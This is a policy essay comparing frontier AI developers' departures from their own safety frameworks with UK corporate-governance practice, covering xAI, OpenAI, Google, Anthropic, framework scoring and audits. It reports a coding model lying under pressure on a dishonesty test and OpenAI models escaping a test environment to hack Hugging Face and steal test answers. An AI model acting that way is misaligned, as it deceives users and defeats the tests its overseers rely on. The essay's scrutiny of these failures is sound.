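Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testers 20 working days with every new model before release, but the developer wants to release its next model after five because a rival is about to launch a similar product. Doing so would break the framework, and the developer could face a penalty in California. It can instead change "20 working days" to "adequate time", publish the new version with a justification, release the model after five days, and truthfully report that it followed its framework. A British board that wants to keep a long-serving chair does not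 have this option, because it cannot rewrite Provision 19.

The developer would be wise to publish the change before releasing the model, because the California statute allows 30 days for publication but does not make clear which version binds the developer in the meantime.

Rewriting also reduces how often a company has to explain itself. A British company has to repeat its reasons every year, but the developer justifies the change once, and from then on readers judge it by the "adequate time" standard. The developer can also justify the change by discussing testing policy in general, without mentioning the model it wanted to release early.

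Counts of deviations mean much less under this system because developers write their own commitments. Researchers could compare British companies because they all reported against the same code. A developer with precise commitments may break several, while one that promises only "appropriate" safeguards may never break any, even if it takes fewer precautions. The law also penalises companies for breaking commitments but not for making vague ones, so a company worried about enforcement has a reason to promise less. New York's requirement for detail reduces this incentive but probably does not remove it.

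Developers need to be able to change their frameworks. If a test no longer detects the danger it was designed for, the developer should replace it at once, and reporting a deviation from the old method every year would be pointless. Corporate codes also change, but the companies that have to follow them don't write them, whereas a developer can change its own framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

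The EU code limits this freedom more than the American laws do. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which limits how far they can lower their standards. Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. If a company replaces 20 days with "adequate time", the AI Office can see the change and ask whether the new wording still meets the code.

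The FRC's criteria for explaining a deviation would work equally well for a change to a framework. In the invented case, the developer might write that it had updated its testing commitments to reflect an evolving understanding of best practice. Any developer could write this about any change, and readers would not learn from it that the testing period had become shorter.

A better justification would state that the minimum period had fallen from 20 working days to five, starting with the next model. It might add that the outside testers of the last three models had reported every serious problem by the fourth day. It would also acknowledge that slower tests might now fail to catch something before release, include a commitment to let testers keep their access for another 15 days, and give a date for reviewing the change. The testers could confirm or dispute much of this.

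Both versions would appear to satisfy the Californian statute. Readers also need the old framework to judge either one, but the statute does not require the company to keep it online.

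## How frontier developers have explained their departures

Frontier developers seldom announce departures from their safety frameworks. Outsiders usually find out by comparing the framework with the model card or system card, the developer's published report on a new model's tests. The best-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026 and involve xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### A coding model above xAI's limit

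xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. One condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model lies if it says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question.

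Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result did not currently raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible for the rate, because that training teaches the model to answer any question that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

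xAI disclosed the score but did not mention the limit. A reader who had not seen the framework would not have known that xAI had departed from it. Some British companies did much the same when they described executives' pensions in the pay section without calling them deviations.

The reason is specific to this model and has some merit, since a programmer who wants a bug fixed is rarely in the tourist's position. But xAI's limit had no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat and gives this as its reason for running the same tests as on its main model, Grok 4.

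*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, questions why coding agents should be exempt from a limit meant to prevent loss of control. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this risk may be greater when a model acts on its own. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Neither critic reports a reply from xAI.

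The blog post also argues that the limit itself was poor. MASK mostly measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which reveals little about whether it would pursue goals of its own. A limit of 50% is also laxer than it sounds, because refusals and evasions do not count as dishonest. An older model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. If the post is right, xAI broke a commitment that offered little protection. xAI could have defended the release on that ground, but disowning the limit six days after publishing it would have been embarrassing.

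Outsiders could compare the score with the limit, and anyone with access to the model could try to repeat the test. Only xAI could tell how many people used the model as a general assistant.

Later models came close to the limit. In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The model was within the limit only when it reasoned first, and xAI's framework did not specify which setting counted.

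xAI revised the framework in December 2025 to comply with the Californian statute. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the limit has the same wording and still no exception for coding models, although xAI had already relied on one. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains neither a numerical limit nor any mention of MASK. xAI will now release a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", based on an overall judgement of the evidence. The document gives no reason for dropping the limit.

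### OpenAI and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards each requires. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

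In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes how OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model. The company acknowledged that this monitoring did not happen in real time and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

OpenAI added a note saying it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no robust test for this ability, but its substitute tests gave no evidence that the model had it.

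Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore California law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts had confirmed the test results. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

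The more natural reading of the framework is that High cybersecurity capability requires the safeguards even without long-range autonomy, though the text gives OpenAI's interpretation some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the table's entry for High cybersecurity capability, but it is in the column that describes the risks. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. Neither Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, nor the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding*, found the text ambiguous.

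OpenAI could also have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. Its framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments that can show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The company would have had to set out its evidence, but it would not have had to reinterpret its own rule.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not take the same approach to autonomy. Mowshowitz argues that it should have, because it could not rule out High autonomy either. The published evidence is mixed. In the system card, OpenAI reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and that its own tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside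 test of multi-stage attacks.

Outsiders can check the framework's wording and weigh these results, but they can't see how widely OpenAI's staff used the model or what evidence the internal experts considered.

The explanation is harder to accept because OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document that reported on the model the rule would have covered. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Still, readers could dispute the explanation only because OpenAI had written a fairly precise rule and been open about its monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law but worries that enforcing it would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them.

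### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. They did this to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that its newest models lacked long-range autonomy.

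Several critics told Nolan, for a Fortune article published on 25 July, that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached that threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed with the critics but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the vulnerabilities used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report.

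Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the Critical standard to another model, the upcoming Astra. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

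OpenAI says the threshold made it stop some work, but some training and testing of Astra went ahead under the new controls. The 2025 framework may allow this, since it lets development resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But it does not define that standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new controls met it. They also have only OpenAI's word that the pauses happened. The company reported great cost and delay, though after the Hugging Face incident it also had an interest in looking careful.

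### Missing test reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Fortune (2025). At the Seoul summit, the company had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. It published a model card the following month. This was a departure without any explanation, though anyone could see that the report was missing.

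xAI was also late in updating the framework itself. In February 2025, its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but xAI took six. The draft included thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4's results in hacking tests exceeded them, but this did not breach the draft because xAI had intended the thresholds only for future models. The final version left the thresholds out, so readers could not use them to assess xAI's next models.

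Google's case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional evaluations and confirmed that it could launch the model safely. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

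That inference is plausible but uncertain, because Deep Think's reasoning mode could account for part of the higher score. Google could have resolved this by naming the underlying model and publishing the additional evaluations. If those evaluations existed, Google may have kept its commitment to test and failed only to disclose the results. Outsiders could check the scores and release dates, but not which model was running or what Google had tested.

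### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a certain level of capability. In February 2026, it published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause.

Gallagher quotes two explanations from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

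Any frontier developer could give Kaplan's reason, and Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky's explanation is more informative because it reflects badly on the old policy and gives readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's past assessments. Some German companies similarly objected that a rule in their code was itself flawed. But if commercial pressure distorts a developer's judgement of its own models, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

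The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments", but praised its framework as comparatively detailed. Readers can compare the old and new policies line by line, but have no way to check whether the pressure Karnofsky described ever changed a decision.

The revision probably had no legal consequences, because the promise was in a voluntary policy and not in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the state can enforce. Anthropic wrote this separate document for the Californian statute and published it shortly before the statute took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its promises are thus vaguer than those in the voluntary policy.

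### How good were the explanations?

The table applies most of the FRC's criteria to these cases. It leaves out Anthropic, which changed its rule instead of departing from it.

| Case | Identifies the commitment | Gives a specific reason | Discusses the risk | Gives a timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | No | Yes | Briefly, to dismiss it | No |
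| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Yes | Clearer wording in "future versions" |
| Google, Deep Think | Only when asked | Yes, but hard to check | No | No |

OpenAI's explanation is the fullest, and it compares well with most explanations that researchers found in British annual reports. It also drew the most detailed criticism, because it gave critics more to examine. xAI's reason for Grok Code Fast 1 would count as specific in most of the British studies, which again shows that a specific reason can be weak.

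These cases are a poor guide to how often developers break their commitments. They involve only four companies, and they attracted attention because critics thought something had gone wrong. Nobody has counted the commitments that developers kept. Much of the evidence also comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules.

Some departures may also have escaped notice. Readers could identify the one in Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had published both a numerical limit and the score that exceeded it. If a developer skipped a promised internal test and didn't mention it in its report, outsiders would have no result to compare with the promise.

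### Scoring the commitments

Researchers can avoid choosing notorious cases by assessing every developer's framework in the same way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm promises. They averaged the scores in four equally weighted areas.

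| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

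The last row describes an imaginary framework that combines the best practices found across the twelve. It would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The researchers deliberately used a standard that older industries took decades to reach, which makes the low scores less damning.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For example, anyone could see that a score of 71.9% was above the limit in xAI's August 2025 framework, but the same score would not establish a breach of the June 2026 version, because xAI could find the risk acceptable overall.

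The study measures what companies promise, and the researchers state that companies may not keep those promises. They assessed the Anthropic policy that preceded version 3.0, so Anthropic's top score does not apply to its current policy. xAI scored the same as Anthropic on risk analysis, although it had already released a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

Rankings also depend on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, and they ranked that framework third. They disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score.

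Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is thinner. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reviewed the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments at the summit and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully done what they promised. Stelling and colleagues later listed twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had promised one but not produced it. These counts mostly show whether a document exists, which is the easiest part of the promise to check. A stricter study of compliance would have to look for evidence that the company carried out each firm commitment, such as a promised test, for each model.

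### Third-party compliance reviews

Even a careful outside reader depends on what a developer decides to publish. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was moderately reassured by it, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which the public had no way to check.

In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation examines a developer's records and staff practices to see whether the developer has followed its own framework. According to Gallagher, most proposals for fixing the present system involve some form of independent auditing, and a new institute called AVERI has begun to develop the methods for it. Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

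A review would have added little in xAI's case, because anyone could compare its 71.9% with its 50% limit. In Google's case, a reviewer could have confirmed within hours which model Deep Think was running on and whether the additional evaluations existed. At OpenAI, a reviewer could have seen how widely staff used GPT-5.3-Codex and what evidence the internal experts had considered. But the dispute over the framework's wording would have remained unless OpenAI had agreed in advance to accept the reviewer's interpretation.

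The direct cost would be small for the largest developers. If five reviewers worked for eight weeks at $15,000 per person per week, the review would cost $600,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 6% for one that earns $10 million, which is a good reason to limit the most thorough reviews to large developers.

Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Reviewers need to see security arrangements and details of unreleased models, and each additional person with access could leak them or become a target for thieves. Reviewing before every release would cause delays, while an annual review might find a breach only after millions of people had used the model. Staff may write down fewer of their doubts if they expect an outsider to read them. A reviewer who depends on the developer for repeat business may be reluctant to report a serious breach. Stelling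 and colleagues add that a company could meet a promise of outside auditing with auditors who lack expertise or independence.

Gallagher's main objection is that an audit is only as good as the standard it applies. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it complied, because the framework requires so little. In American financial reporting, by contrast, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, rather than the companies themselves.

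Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI: the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. Dean Ball argues against detailed rules from policymakers because the technology changes too fast for them to define the best standards. Licensed private bodies could perhaps update their methods more quickly than a legislature, but they would need a strict regulator, since developers would have good reason to choose the most lenient body.
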